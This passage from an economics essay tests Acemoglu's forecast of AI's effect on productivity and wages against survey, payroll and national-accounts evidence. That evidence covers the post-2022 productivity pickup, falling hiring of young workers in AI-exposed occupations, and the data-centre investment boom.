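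There are good reasons to doubt both conditions. People judge their own time savings badly. The developers in METR's study thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The survey also records hours saved only in broad brackets, from less than one hour to more than four.

Estimating output from saved hours requires a further assumption about what workers do with the time. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) calculated in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* that users who saved 5.4% of their hours would raise the productivity of the whole workforce by 1.1%. But an agent at the lettings agency who finishes an email six minutes early may take a longer break, in which case the agency lets no more flats than before.

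Employers report much less. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. The two surveys could both be right, because a manager may not notice that employees have saved 2% of their time, especially if the employees use that time for themselves. The executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, about as much as Acemoglu forecasts for GDP over ten years.

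Executives in another survey described a kind of gain that Acemoglu's formula doesn't count. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that gains at US firms seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. Measured gains were smaller than the ones executives perceived, so the survey is a reason to look for channels outside the formula but doesn't show how large they are.

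### The rise in productivity growth since 2022

US productivity growth has picked up since the pandemic. Output per hour in businesses outside farming grew by 2.16% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, compared with 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019, according to SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. The extra growth adds up to about 1.8% over the later period. The same article reports that the St. Louis Fed researchers estimate the hours workers said they saved would raise productivity by 1.3%, so AI could account for about 70% of the extra growth.

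Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November. They conclude that AI's effect on productivity growth appears small so far and that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. EIG dates the faster growth to mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. At that time, investment in AI was still small relative to the economy, and the pandemic had set off a wave of new businesses and job changes.

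Productivity growth also hasn't risen much as more people have used AI. Output per worker in the whole economy grew by 2.17% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). That is close to the 2.16% for the earlier period, although the earlier figure measures output per hour. If AI were driving this growth, its rapid spread should have made growth accelerate, unless older causes of growth weakened at the same time.

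Comparisons between industries also suggest that AI has played a small role in the productivity pickup. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries account for most of it. Industries that adopted more AI grew faster, but this explains little of the overall pickup. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sorted industries into three groups by exposure to AI. Productivity grew fastest in the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services, but this was also true before generative AI.

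The best evidence for a larger effect comes from the information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker grew by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, up from an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so it accounts for roughly 7% of output. Six extra percentage points of growth in 7% of the economy add about 0.4 points to overall growth in one year, compared with 0.07 points a year in Acemoglu's TFP forecast.

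One problem with this comparison is that output per worker rises when a sector installs more equipment, and data centres have a lot of equipment and few workers. TFP would subtract the contribution of the extra chips. Much of the growth may also come from selling AI services to other firms, which does not show that those firms have become more productive. And a single year is a short period for a sector whose growth has always been unusual.

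Although the effect so far is small, Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think it likely that AI will have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the transition is still ahead.

### Why gains can take years to appear

Adjustment costs can hide a productivity gain at first. Suppose the five agents at the lettings agency work a total of 200 hours a week, and AI lets them do the same work in 196. In the first year, they also spend six hours a week putting old records into a usable form, learning the software and agreeing who checks its output. That year, the agency uses 202 hours a week to let the same number of flats, so its measured productivity falls by about 1%. When the preparation ends, its productivity is about 2% higher than before it adopted AI.

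The agency has in effect spent a year building an asset made up of organised records and a new way of working. National accounts include the hours that went into it but largely leave out the asset itself. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high later, when they use what they have built. This produces the J-shaped path that Acemoglu mentions.

Soto and colleagues describe other ways the statistics can miss a gain. In many services, statisticians estimate output from revenue. If AI halves the price of translation and a translation firm's revenue falls, the statistics may show less output even though the firm translates more. When a firm buys AI to make something else, the benefit shows up in that product and is hard to trace back to AI.

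Researchers at the San Francisco Fed compare the present with the mid-1990s, just before the productivity boom from computers and the internet became visible. They think the US may be in the early part of a boom that will become clear only in retrospect (Fortune, 2026).

This explanation is plausible, but today's statistics would look the same whether the gains were delayed or never came. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between industries with high and low exposure to AI. That test could distinguish the two cases earlier than economy-wide figures could, although productivity may grow faster in exposed industries for other reasons.

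### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records give a more detailed picture of employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that were in the data for the whole period from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by the same GPT-4 ratings that Acemoglu uses and divided them into fifths.

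They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

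The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because young workers left or lost exposed jobs at a higher rate than others. The decline is largest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. Where they use it mainly as an aid, employment of young workers was flat or rising in the main results, though later usage data show a less clear pattern. This supports Acemoglu's distinction between automation, which displaces workers, and task complementarity, which need not.

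Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and list several reasons for caution. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to 9. That adjustment would be wrong if AI affects graduates' jobs because it can do what they learned at university.

Exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic, and some of the later fall reversed that boom. But the gap had returned to its 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022, and it kept widening for more than three years afterward. A bigger concern is that between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a national survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

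Evidence from other countries is mixed. Other researchers have found lower hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in both the UK and the US, beginning in 2022, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report economic effects smaller than 1% in Denmark. A general slowdown in hiring can look like an effect of AI, because people in exposed jobs are more likely to start work at 22 or later, after university. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

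When the Census Bureau asked firms around the start of 2026 how AI had affected their total number of workers over six months, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease, as Tabarrok notes. The answers would not reflect some of what the payroll study found, since a firm that recruits fewer graduates may not connect this with its use of AI.

### Does this fit a model with full employment?

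In Acemoglu's model, young people who can't get jobs exposed to AI take other work, and wages adjust until everyone has a job. Payroll records should then show more young workers than usual moving into less exposed jobs, and lower pay where AI has taken over tasks.

Neither pattern is clear. In the three less exposed fifths of occupations, employment grew by between 5% and 16% depending on the age group, and the youngest workers' 10% growth was not unusual. Across the whole sample, employment fell by about 2% for the youngest workers but grew for every older group. Some of the young workers missing from the sample may be at small firms, which ADP's records under-represent, or in part-time work or further study. Others may be unemployed, a possibility the model doesn't include.

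Base pay differed little between more and less exposed jobs, and the starting pay of young recruits had no obvious link to exposure. In the task model with σ at 0.5, a fall in demand that cut employment by 19% at unchanged wages would instead cut relative pay by about a third if wages could adjust freely and the workers could not move to other jobs. The records show no fall in pay close to that size, although they leave out bonuses, overtime and shares.

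The simplest explanation is that employers are reluctant to change salaries, so when they need fewer junior staff they hire fewer. The displacement effect then appears first as fewer jobs, and lower pay may follow later. Acemoglu's research on past automation is consistent with this, since groups that lost tasks worked fewer hours as well as earning less. The full-employment assumption is therefore defensible for the end of a long adjustment but misleading for the first years, and a forecast of the average wage leaves out people who have no job.

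Some economists replace the assumption. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* draws on the job-search theory of Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides, in which there is always some unemployment because firms and workers have to search for each other.

The difference between age groups is harder for Acemoglu's method to explain than the lack of wage cuts. His method assigns exposure by occupation, so a 23-year-old accountant and a 45-year-old accountant are equally exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, which new graduates mostly rely on, and complements knowledge that comes with practice. Their explanation is closer to the job-level models, such as Gans's, in which an assistant can lose a job because AI drafts the letters while the solicitor keeps the case.

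Flat pay fits Autor and Thompson's theory less well, because the theory predicts that pay will rise or fall depending on which tasks AI takes. The theory could still hold if the two effects roughly cancel out or salaries have not yet adjusted.

### Data centres and the labour share

Acemoglu's first GDP estimate rests on his view that firms using generative AI need little equipment of their own. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, most firms that adopted AI rent it from suppliers and have added little capital themselves, which supports his view.

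The suppliers own the equipment. When the lettings agency pays for a chatbot, the subscription is a running cost for the agency, while the chips and buildings are an investment by the technology company. Acemoglu's formula covers the whole economy, so it should include both. The case against his baseline therefore depends on data centres, which have grown very quickly.

A Federal Reserve forecast from December 2025, quoted in the America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market*, put investment in US data centres at an annual rate of $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026. That is 1.3% of the GDP of about $28 trillion that Acemoglu uses. The investment boom he considers would require only about 0.7% of GDP a year beyond replacing worn-out capital.

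The two percentages are not strictly comparable. Data-centre spending includes computing unrelated to AI, and chips become outdated quickly, so a growing share of the spending will only replace old ones. Technology companies also use the capacity for research and for training new models, and they sell its services around the world. Carollo and colleagues point out that these companies are building for expected demand as well as current use. The boom therefore shows that investors expect AI to do much more work than Acemoglu predicts, but they could be wrong.

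Building data centres also raises GDP before anyone becomes more productive by using them. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, trace how this investment enters the national accounts. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, though in some quarters imports of computers and parts offset much of the contribution. Neither the investment nor its contribution to growth measures the cost savings that Acemoglu's TFP forecast is about.

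The investment boom affects wages through the return on capital. Acemoglu's forecast of a 1% wage gain assumes that this return barely changes, and a rise of little more than a tenth of a percentage point could cancel the gain. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) says data-centre investment is pushing interest rates up, but lower investment in housing offsets this for now. If money for data centres is being diverted from housing, the total amount of capital is less flexible than his forecast assumes, and the outcome for wages would be worse than a 1% gain, at least until saving rises.

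There is no comparable evidence yet on the labour share. Acemoglu expects it to fall by 0.31 percentage points over the decade, or about 0.03 points a year, which is less than the official figure often moves in a single quarter. A larger effect would probably appear first among AI producers, because a data centre needs few workers. Output per worker in the information sector rose by 13.7% in a year, so labour's share there has fallen unless pay rose nearly as fast or the sector's prices dropped.

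### Findings that fit more than one model

The table sets each finding beside what Acemoglu's model and its rivals would lead one to expect.

| Finding | Acemoglu's model | Rival models and forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Little effect on national productivity | Expected for the whole decade | Expected until firms reorganise or AI spreads further |
| No widespread job losses | Expected, because wages adjust | Expected while most jobs still include tasks for people |
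| Workers report saving 2.2% of hours | Too high, unless little of the time becomes output | Fits forecasts between Korinek and colleagues' modest and substantial scenarios |
| Less hiring of young people in exposed jobs, with flat pay | Explains lower demand, but not the age gap or the flat pay | Job-level models can explain the age gap, but most predict some change in pay |
| Data-centre boom | Larger than his investment case | Expected if AI will soon do much more work |

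The first two rows don't distinguish between the models, although people often cite them as evidence for Acemoglu. Even Aghion and Bunel's forecast, which is about ten times his, would add only 0.68 percentage points a year to growth once the gains arrived. That is close to the whole pickup since 2022, so a large gain from AI could be hard to tell apart from the older causes that Carollo and colleagues describe.

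The hours that workers save are a sharper test, because both Acemoglu and his critics have to make an assumption about them. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that the share of work hours saved rose from 1.6% in early 2025 to 2.2% a year later. At Acemoglu's labour share of costs, that increase would add about 0.3% to TFP in one year, four times his yearly rate. His forecast can hold only if most of the reported time savings are not real or go into something other than output.
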